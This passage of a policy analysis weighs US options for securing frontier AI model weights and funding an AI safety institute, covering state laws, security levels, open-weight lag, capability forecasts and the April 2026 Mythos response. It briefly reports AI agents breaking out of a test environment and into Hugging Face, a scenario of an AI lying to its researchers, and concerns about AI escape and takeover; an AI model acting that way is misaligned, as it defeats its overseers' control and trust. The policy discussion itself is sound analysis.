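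Congress may add to these rules. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The FY2027 defense act was still unsettled on 17 November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The House version includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*, and a framework for deploying AI models faster. Both concern the Pentagon's own use of AI. In November, members of Congress were also trying to use the bill to tighten chip export controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

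#### Legal minimums

A legal minimum for security would apply to every frontier developer, whether or not it wants government contracts. So far, legislators have mostly required companies to publish a plan, which is a much weaker requirement than meeting a given level of security.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But each company decides what its framework promises. A developer that plans only for attacks by criminals can comply by saying so and following its plan, even if a foreign intelligence service could easily steal its weights.

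SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft by a foreign state that had harmed no one would probably not have to report it to California under this requirement.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds the first state requirement for annual independent audits, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Audits should make it harder for a company to publish a good plan and then neglect it. However, if auditors measure each company against its own plan, companies with modest plans will pass more easily than those with ambitious ones.

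Publication still lets customers, investors and officials compare companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both drawn criticism for vague or weakened promises that nobody would have noticed without public documents. Publication also costs little. A duty to reach SL3 would cost far more, since the security team alone might cost $150 million a year at a company with 5,000 employees. But it would make the weakest company improve, which publication can't do if that company is willing to put up with bad press.

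Any such duty would have to become stricter in stages. By the agenda's estimates, a law passed in early 2027 could require SL3 by 2028 and SL4 by about 2030. Companies couldn't meet an SL5 requirement at first, and can't be expected to meet one without the help described above. The law would also have to specify which models need which level, because requiring SL4 for every experimental model would be wasteful.

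The main federal proposals don't take this approach. Anthropic's draft bill would require published safety plans, outside evaluators and incident reports, and would override some state laws on the same subjects, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers submit powerful models to the NSA before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would look for dangerous abilities, so a developer could pass the review even if its model weights were poorly protected.

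Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators had discussed a duty of care for AI companies. A duty of care usually means taking reasonable precautions, with a court deciding afterwards what was reasonable. It could cover weak security, but a theft that stays secret might never reach a court.

#### Subsidies and government sites

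If better security mostly benefits the public, the public has a reason to help pay for it. Gekker and colleagues suggest grants, tax incentives, and promises to buy from companies that reach a verified security level. A tax credit for a quarter of that $150 million security team would cost the Treasury about $38 million a year per company, or nearly $190 million for five. Much of this would pay for security measures the companies would have taken anyway. Congress could avoid some of the waste by paying only for measures above SL3, where companies have the least incentive to act on their own, and only after an outside party has verified them.

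The government could also provide the buildings. The agenda points to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear materials and secrets. Companies could train or store their most sensitive models there, and the government could protect the site with its own guards and counterintelligence staff. Such partnerships often run for more than 20 years, so a company would be committing itself to work with several future administrations.

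This is by far the most expensive option. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of its FY2027 defense plans, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That money is for the government's own computing, but it shows what facilities on this scale cost. Fist and colleagues recommend a single prototype, which would cost much less and show whether researchers can work productively there before anyone commits to more.

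### What the institute could do

The institute could help most by turning the security levels into verifiable requirements. RAND has listed roughly what each level involves, but Gekker and colleagues want a standard that defines when each level applies, which controls satisfy it, and how to verify them. They want the requirements to be measurable, such as a time limit for a monitor to detect an intrusion, because a company can claim to meet a rule that only calls for "adequate" protection.

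The institute is well placed to coordinate security standards for AI companies because it is part of NIST and already works with the NSA and the Pentagon. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues adds to NIST's main catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, and Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to draw on the same series of publications. If the three agencies wrote separate rules, companies could face conflicting requirements.

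The U.S. House of Representatives' AI Security and Innovation Act would give the institute much of this job. Under the June draft, the institute would support voluntary security standards for data centers and hardware, assess whether developers adopt them, and study what prevents adoption. It would also have to define a "covered frontier system" within 180 days and keep the definition up to date. That definition could determine which companies a future security law binds. The rival House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), gives the institute a similar role in writing standards, but authorizes only $10 million for FY2027 and explicitly does not require companies to share data with it.

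At the Institute for Progress's rate, a dozen people working on security standards would cost about $4 million a year, or two-fifths of the AI Safety Institute's current budget. If that budget stayed flat, the AI Safety Institute would have to run fewer model tests to pay for them.

Checking compliance would be harder for the institute, whose staff test models, not building security or whether employees can be bribed. The Pentagon's CMMC program could be a model. NIST wrote the underlying security requirements, and for many contracts private assessors certify that a company meets them. The institute could write the AI standard and set the rules for assessors, while government hackers tested the few companies that claim the highest security levels. Because companies would pay their assessors, the assessors would have a reason to be lenient, so the government would have to repeat some of the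 checks.

The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, so it could also help decide when stricter security should apply. If it found before release that a model could break into well-defended networks, that finding could trigger SL4 protection for the model's weights. Today developers make that decision themselves, under policies they can rewrite.

The House bill might hinder government action on security because it bans regulating developers based on what they share with the institute. A Pentagon contract rule based on the institute's findings might count as regulation, and a compulsory security level almost certainly would. Congress could make an exception for security, but companies might then share less with the institute.

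## Objections to tighter security

In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that closing American models to keep them from China would not work. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from able to prevent theft. He argued that the best models would then be available to a few large companies and those adversaries, but not to start-ups and universities. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But some supporters of tighter security accept parts of his argument.

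### How quickly rivals catch up

A company gains less by guarding its model if a rival publishes an equally good one a few months later. The delay was about three months in the latest measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a public closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December the leading open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

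Most other measurements show a longer gap. *Open-weight models* collects findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers hacking. The British institute, AISI, also measured hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, while the US institute, then called CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a wider set of benchmarks. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and separates those with published questions from those with secret ones.

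| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Many abilities combined | 3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many abilities combined | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | A suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
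| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can train a model to do well on published test questions, which probably makes some open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Six months is therefore a fair working estimate of how far open models trail the frontier.

AI can also improve a lot in a few months. Epoch AI found that the average lag of four months in early 2026 amounted to about the same difference in ability as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

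Most of these figures count from the day a closed model became public, although its developer may have had it for months by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a new ability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it.

### What six months of protection is worth

Suppose a company finishes training a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after the release. Someone who steals the weights on the day training ends gets a nine-month head start over anyone who waits for the open-weight model. The head start shrinks to six months if the theft happens on release day, and to almost nothing if it happens six months later. Security spending is therefore most useful for the newest, unreleased models. A company could relax its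 protection of an older model once people can download one that is just as capable.

A thief who keeps access to the network gains more, because they can steal each new model as soon as the company has trained it. The thief's country would then keep up with the leader for as long as the access lasted.

The gap with rivals also affects how much a company or government should spend on security. Suppose a theft would cost society $50 billion if rivals were a year behind, and the harm shrinks in proportion to the gap. If rivals were six months behind, the theft would cost $25 billion. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point would then be worth $250 million a year instead of $500 million. If the measure cost $300 million a year, it would be worth buying with a one-year gap but not with a six-month one.

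Harm may not shrink so evenly. A model that can do much of AI research would help a thief build its successor, so a six-month head start could grow. Much of the damage from a hacking model would probably come in the first weeks, before defenders had fixed the flaws it could find.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 what can happen when that time runs out. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A theft would give attackers a stronger model sooner. Six months is enough time to fix a browser, but probably not for a hospital to replace old equipment or a government to prepare for an engineered disease.

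### Copying without theft, and the need for chips

Distillation weakens the case for guarding weights, because it lets rivals copy a model's abilities without stealing the weights. Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies suggest that this happens on a large scale. But rivals can distill only models they can query. If a company keeps its best model for internal research, outsiders can't distill it, and that is also the model most worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets an SL5 company must protect.

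Better defenses may already be lengthening the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger protection against distillation in October, and that developers now reveal less of their models' reasoning, which makes copying harder. The US government has also tightened its rules on data centers that rent out computing power, which Chinese companies had been using to get access to advanced chips in Asia. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, though Raschka's December figure for Kimi doesn't show this yet. If that forecast is right, how quickly rivals catch up depends partly on how well the leaders protect themselves, so a short gap today is a weak reason to give up on protection.

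Protecting know-how is harder to justify when rivals are likely to find the same idea on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. They also note that a thief without the chips to use a stolen method could sell it to a company that has them. Some potential buyers have many chips. DeepSeek, for example, has spent a total of about $1.6 billion on servers, according to analysts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite.

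Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one and costs a small fraction as much. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the Zero Energy test, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. A chip shortage would stop a criminal gang from training a frontier model but not from using a stolen one. The shortage would do more to limit a state that wanted to run millions of copies to speed up research or supply a whole economy.

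### Slower research

Some advocates of strong security, including Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, agree that it could slow research badly. Safety research would slow too, because Thiergart and colleagues would put even interpretability research inside the weight enclaves, where only tested and approved code can run. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work, often write a short script, look at the result and change the script, many times a day. If each version had to wait a day for approval, ten small experiments that now fit into an afternoon would take two working weeks.

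A company could reduce the delay by approving a flexible set of tools once, or by letting researchers work more freely on older models. Researchers can also use open-weight models, which don't need to be isolated, and AISI already does some of its own safety research on them. However, some dangerous behavior may appear only in the newest models, which a company would restrict most tightly.

The burden looks modest at the lower security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the first two levels for protecting know-how add little to it, and that defense contractors and other regulated businesses already follow rules similar to the third. AI researchers, who were barely represented in the study, might find the same rules more burdensome.

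The burden of the strictest security may shrink as AI takes over more of the research. A company's own AI agents could work inside the isolated network, and they don't need to travel, work from home or hold video calls.

Tighter security can also put the first company to adopt it at a disadvantage. Google has warned that it may take the strictest measures only if other developers do the same. The size of the disadvantage depends on how much security slows research, which nobody has measured. If a company has a six-month lead and security slows its research by 10 percent, it loses about 1.2 months of its lead every year. A theft could erase the whole lead. On those figures, the slowdown is worth accepting if the security lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. With a three-month lead, it would have to lower the chance by at least 40 points.

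This calculation overstates the benefit of security in one way, because the company would rebuild its lead after a single theft as it trained new models. It also understates the benefit by leaving out the harm from criminals or terrorists who obtained a stolen copy. If security slowed research by half, though, the company would lose its whole six-month lead within a year, and no reduction in theft could make up for that.

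### Hidden dangers and concentrated power

Kokotajlo worries that secrecy would keep the public from learning about dangerous AI. In his 2025 essay, he predicts that the leaders of a project to build AGI would hide their best systems for longer and longer because they feared a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. A few dozen people would then decide whether those systems were safe. The White House would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because any of them could leak. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

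Warnings can get lost inside a company even without strict secrecy, as happened at OpenAI in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Limiting information to the staff who need it would probably make such failures more common.

Kokotajlo wants companies to guard their weights but tell the public what their strongest internal models can do, along with a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models. He thinks companies and officials tend to exaggerate the downsides of such openness, since foreign governments will learn most of the information by spying anyway.

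*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also calls for both protection against theft and disclosure. It asks developers to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research. That would help officials, but the public might still not be told. Kokotajlo expects a project's leaders to involve the president early by asking for help with security. After that, the president might see a whistleblower as a traitor.

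Some of the measures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list would conflict with Kokotajlo's plan. At the fourth level for know-how, a company reviews what its employees publish, while Kokotajlo wants staff to be able to criticize the safety case online without approval. That level also includes planting false details in documents to trace leaks, which could mislead the company's own safety researchers. But the second level already includes whistleblower protection, so a company can tighten security without silencing everyone who sees a problem.

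Secrecy could also concentrate power. Kokotajlo fears that the few people in charge of a superhuman AI could use it to take over the government or, less drastically, to escape responsibility for reckless decisions. One reader of his essay replied that publicity would not help much, because power would go to whoever chose the AI's goals, whether the company or the president. This risk is a good reason to want laws on who may control such a system, but a poor reason to leave the weights unguarded, since theft would only add another owner whom the public can't hold to account.

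The problem Zuckerberg feared for start-ups and universities has so far been less serious than he expected, because they can download a model about three months behind the best one on sale.

### Foreign-born staff

Rules against spies can fall hardest on employees who were born abroad. The fourth level for know-how strictly limits international travel and requires employees to report relationships. An engineer with parents in Shanghai would have to report more and could travel home less freely than a colleague with parents in Ohio, even if they were equally loyal. Government clearances normally require US citizenship, so a company that limited sensitive work to people with clearances would exclude many of its researchers.

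The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, but several of its cases against scientists of Chinese descent collapsed. Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the program in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice, but that the program had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. If tighter security created a similar perception of AI companies, they could lose researchers, because they recruit worldwide, and some of those researchers might go to work for foreign competitors.

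Insiders do spy, as the conviction of a former Google engineer shows, but a system that watched all employees for unusual copying might have caught him. Limits on outgoing data and two-person approval also apply to everyone equally. Companies can't avoid personal checks entirely, but they can confine the most intrusive ones to the small group with access to the weights and give staff a way to appeal.

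### Races, pauses and treaties

Tighter security might feed a race between countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that an American crash program to build superintelligence would provoke China into countermeasures, because Beijing would not accept a permanent disadvantage. But they also want stronger protection for model weights, to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their warning is therefore about a national drive for dominance, which could happen with or without good security.

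Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make a race worse, because rivals would speed up whenever a company announced a milestone. He now expects them to go about as fast as they can regardless. If so, secrecy does little to slow them down.

Some supporters of tighter security argue that it would make a slowdown easier. A company whose rivals are six months behind can stop for almost six months without losing its lead, but not if a rival has already stolen its weights. In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, researchers find that their company's AI has been lying to them about the results of interpretability research. The company has to choose between continuing and going back to a less capable model, while China is only a few months behind.

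A treaty limiting AI development would have a similar problem. Inspectors could look for large training runs, which take many chips and a lot of electricity. But a country that stole a finished model would not need a training run, so inspectors would have none to find. Each government would also worry that the other might steal the strongest existing model.

Secure weights are probably necessary for a long slowdown, but they are not enough because open-weight developers would keep working. A pause much longer than those developers' lag behind the leading companies would need their agreement too. High security could also make a treaty harder to verify, because a shielded building with no outside connection reveals very little to foreign inspectors. The parties would have to agree on how to let inspectors in.

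### Attackers that no company can stop

Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies face threats from states that no company can deal with alone. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it loosened its security promises in February 2026. Some experts RAND interviewed went further and doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Even so, a company can benefit from defenses that the strongest states can beat. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 operations a year that could get past SL3, but only a handful that could get past SL4. A company that moved from SL3 to SL4 would shut out most intelligence agencies, and the remaining few would have to choose between going after its weights and going after their most important military targets.

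Delaying a theft is also useful, and if rivals do catch up within months, a company only has to delay it for months. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day on outgoing data, a thief would need 200 days to remove the useful part of a 2-terabyte model. Even if the theft began the day training ended, it would take up most of a nine-month head start. At the stricter limit that RAND suggests for SL4, the same theft would take two years, and by then anyone could probably download a better model.

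The experts who advised Gekker and colleagues rated a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as their top priority, ahead of any technical defense. They presumably don't expect defenses alone to keep states out. Doubts about whether security can stop determined states are most serious for SL5, where a company would accept the heaviest restrictions for protection that RAND describes only as plausible.

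### Security in general and particular designs

Only two of the objections apply to every kind of security. Any protection is less valuable when rivals are close behind, and every serious measure costs money and takes some research time. Both are good reasons to limit spending, particularly on models that open-weight rivals have already matched, but neither justifies leaving the newest models unprotected.

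The other objections depend on what a company protects and how. A company can protect its weights by keeping few copies, restricting access and limiting outgoing data, while still publishing test results and letting outsiders query its models. To protect know-how, it has to control what employees read, say and publish and, at higher security levels, where they travel. Most of the secrecy and the unequal treatment of foreign-born staff would come from those controls.

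A company that protected its newest weights at SL4 and its methods at a much lower level would therefore avoid most of the harm. That choice carries more risk from China's leading AI developers than from criminals, who could do little with a training method except sell it.

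## Whether acting early is worth it

People who agree that both measures would help can still disagree about when to fund them. A government that waits will learn which dangers are real and which defenses work, but the danger may arrive before it finishes its defenses. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, thinks the time to prepare is now, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

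### How much can change during the wait

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model completes on half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) estimates that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

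Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. If a secure site takes 24 months to build, the horizon would be about 100 times longer (6.7 doublings) when the site opened. Money that first arrives with FY2028, on 1 October 2027, is ten months away, and the horizon would grow about sevenfold (2.8 doublings) by then. From a starting point of 27 hours, sevenfold growth gives tasks of four or five working weeks, and hundredfold growth gives tasks of more than a working year.

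These figures extrapolate from a past trend and depend heavily on its rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days over METR's longer record.

| Wait | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 7 times longer | 5 times longer | 3 times longer |
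| 24 months | 100 times longer | 48 times longer | 13 times longer |

Even at the slowest rate, models would change a great deal while workers built the site. But a model that handles tasks 100 times longer isn't 100 times more dangerous, and nobody knows how to convert task length into danger. The formula also gives implausible results over long periods. Over the five years or more that Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take, the fastest rate would produce a model that could do tasks that would take one person 1,400 years.

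Lead time matters most when a company ties tighter security to its models reaching some threshold. Anthropic set its threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. It plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI). In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached that point. METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

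Anthropic may therefore be close to its own threshold, and Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL4 takes two to three years. A company that starts work only when it crosses the threshold will be exposed for most of that time.

### How far to trust the forecasts

METR's tasks are easier to score than most real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can mark them, that models don't have to deal with other agents, and that few tasks punish mistakes. He also criticizes METR for basing its scale on the working times of a small group of people from its own circles. The results are noisy too. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for a single model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

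METR has since added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on them. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is the largest item in IFP's estimate of the institute's budget, and the institute can't yet count on AI to replace the people it would hire for that work.

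Figures from inside companies also suggest a lower level of ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their time horizon on real work at roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such data and the forecasts is growing. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

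OpenAI's other figures are less clear on the rate of growth. Its agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 percent of tasks twice as long by October. Their time horizon therefore more than doubled in seven months, which fits every rate in the table.

Progress could also speed up. METR estimated that about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from the company's use of its own AI, and it saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

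Some forecasts of danger have been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Experts have also underestimated what models can do. The British institute expected that no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy, but one did.

Paul Christiano, who left the institute in July and now sits on OpenAI's board, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls such near-term forecasts outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover. Most of those people think such risks are a few years away, and critics dispute many of their premises.

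### Paying for options

Because the forecasts are so uncertain, advocates of early action look for measures that would be useful under several of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan should not assume the crucial events will come after 2027, but should still work if they do.

Many of the measures under debate would come too late for the shortest forecasts. If AI became extremely dangerous in mid-2027, money from the FY2028 budget would not have arrived and no new site would be open. Companies could still delete spare copies of their weights, restrict outgoing data and cut the number of people with access, all of which take weeks or months. If progress continues at close to METR's rate, a larger institute and SL4 protection would both be ready in time to matter. If progress stalls, the institute could still evaluate Chinese models and SL3 would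 protect work worth billions of dollars, but a company that had built everything for SL5 would have wasted much of what it spent.

Companies can reduce that waste by paying for preparation before construction. Suppose shielding a new data center adds $500 million to its cost and has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, it would prevent a theft that costs society $10 billion. The shielding is worth its price if the chance of such a theft is at least 10 percent, because 10 percent of half of $10 billion is $500 million.

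Now suppose the company spends only $20 million to draw up plans, choose a site and agree with a chipmaker on the features it needs. If that cuts the wait from 24 months to 18 and so avoids a quarter of the harm, the preparation is worth its cost as long as the chance of theft is at least 1.6 percent. All these figures are invented, and the real saving could be smaller. But a company that doubts the alarming forecasts can reasonably pay for the preparation and put off construction.

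### The scramble of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and judged it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies and organizations access so they could look for flaws in their own systems first. IFP judges the government's readiness by the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and concludes that the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings.

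On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Banks had themselves warned that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money, according to Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026).

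Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the White House hastily set up a task force and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April as it sought wider access to Mythos. The government's chief information officer had written that the administration was discussing safeguards for a possible modified version. But a budget official told Nextgov/FCW that this work was "not giving access to anything to agencies" (*OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026).

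The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves, had no access to Mythos on 21 April, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do and the NSA was already using it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA got full access around 10 June, nine weeks after the bankers' meeting, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. By early July it was using the model to audit government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

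A larger budget for the institute would probably not have shortened CISA's wait, because the institute was reportedly already testing Mythos. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies' technology leaders lacked clear direction from the White House on how to get the model and use it. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also disagreed about who was responsible for what. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. The White House could have decided in advance, at almost no cost, which agencies would get a dangerous model and in what order.

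CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. More staff might have helped it use the model sooner, but Axios reported that it was unclear whether turmoil at the agency had delayed its access.

More funding could have improved the warnings to banks and utilities. IFP's $84 million version of the institute would help set up a center for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks, which could have replaced some of the hurried meetings. But Congress didn't pass the FY2026 budget until January, about ten weeks before Mythos, so the institute would have needed the money at least a year earlier. The events of April 2026 are better evidence for acting early in general than for any particular budget.

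The Mythos case also gives a stronger argument for security. The organizations that got the model had time to repair their systems only because attackers didn't have it. If a foreign intelligence service or criminal gang had stolen the weights in March, Anthropic's decision to hold the model back would have achieved much less, and better planning in Washington could not have restored the lost time.

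### Standards written too soon

Models could change thirteenfold or a hundredfold while a site is being built. That is a reason to start early, but it also weakens any design made now, because the designers would be guessing what the site has to protect.

The draft SL5 standard already contains such guesses. Its rule that each weight enclave must fit inside one facility suits a company that trains in one place, but not one that spreads training across several data centers. The building rules also depend on the threat, since a company worried only about stolen weights needs fewer protections than one that also fears sabotage, stolen research ideas or an AI that tries to escape. A company that builds only for weight theft and later decides that sabotage matters too may have to rebuild.

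Thiergart and colleagues describe two ways to stop an attacker from combining individually approved operations to extract data. Chipmakers could design accelerators that check the order of operations, which would take years, or companies could restrict their software to fixed routines they have verified, which would put more of the work on their own engineers. A standard that required one of these in 2027 could lock the industry into the worse choice.

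The draft's March 2026 version covers theft and sabotage by states but leaves measures aimed specifically at misbehaving AI models for later revisions. Within months, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment. Thiergart and colleagues expect that most defenses against spies would also hinder such a model, and a network with no outside connection clearly would. But a company that treated the March version as complete would still lack the measures designed for misbehaving models.

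The draft standard is labeled version 0.1 and invites evidence that would change its requirements, which reduces the danger of setting a standard too early. It also builds on NIST's catalog of controls, so companies that already follow the catalog would not have to start again. This approach is reasonable for guidance but works less well for a law or a 20-year site agreement, which is harder to revise.

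The work that depends least on what the next model can do is worth finishing early. Thick walls, strong locks and the power supply will probably be useful whichever model a company trains, but tests of models' hacking ability go out of date too fast for the institute to finish them early.

### False comfort and stronger measures

Some critics fear that modest steps will make the public and Congress think the problem has been dealt with. A company could advertise that the government had tested its model, and customers could easily assume this meant the government had approved it, even though the institute can't block a release and officials might not let it publish what it found.

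METR's work at Anthropic shows how this might happen. Anthropic invited METR in, decided what it could publish, and has offered six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Mother Jones judges that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners. The work still produced valuable information, and METR openly described the redactions. An institute would create less false comfort if it reported just as clearly what it couldn't check than if it published only a verdict.

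People who want stronger measures often value both proposals but think them far too small. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and security are both much better. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027, and thinks the world needs more time. If they are right, $84 million for testing and a few shielded buildings would only slightly improve the odds of a good outcome.

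The strongest proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Enforcing it would require testing models for those traits, and a ban would do little if another country could steal a model trained before it took effect. A licensing system would also need expert testers. Funding the institute and strengthening security at AI companies would therefore help a government that later chose something stronger.

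Modest steps could still use up limited political attention. Charlie Bullock told Transformer that Congress tends to leave an issue alone for long periods and then act in short bursts, often after something frightening. If Congress used the next burst to pass a $20 million authorization, supporters of licensing might wait years for another. But because bursts are short, Congress is more likely to pass whatever is already drafted, and an experienced institute could help write a stronger law quickly.

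The modest proposals show little sign so far of crowding out the strong ones. The House committee approved Obernolte's bill in June, and members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, the ban in September and a bill for compulsory reviews in November. None has become law, so the harder test will come when one is close to passing.

### How the two measures compare

Security splits into two cases, because SL3 and SL4 take much less time and money than SL5.

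| | Larger institute | Security at SL3 or SL4 | Security at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $60 million to $90 million a year, from taxpayers | About $150 million a year per company for SL3 staff, more for SL4 | No published estimate |
| Speed | Several years to hire a full staff | About one year for SL3, two to three for SL4 | 2028 or 2029 at the earliest |
| Reversibility | Congress can cut the budget each year, but lost experts are hard to replace | Companies can relax most rules | Companies can't recover money spent on buildings and chips |
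| Dependence on company goodwill | High for unreleased models, none for open-weight ones | High, unless a law or contract requires it | High, and companies also need government help |

Funding the institute is the cheaper policy to try. If a larger budget achieved little, Congress could cut it after two or three years, having lost perhaps $200 million. Stronger security costs more and slows research, but it guards against the theft of a company's best model, which nobody could reverse. Tightening security a year too late could therefore do more harm than relaxing it a year too late, which would lose the company some research time.

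Both measures depend partly on companies' goodwill. In April, Anthropic largely decided who could use Mythos, and its first list did not include CISA. The companies' September promises to the White House were also voluntary. More funding can't force a developer to share a model, but the government can make better security a condition of its contracts.

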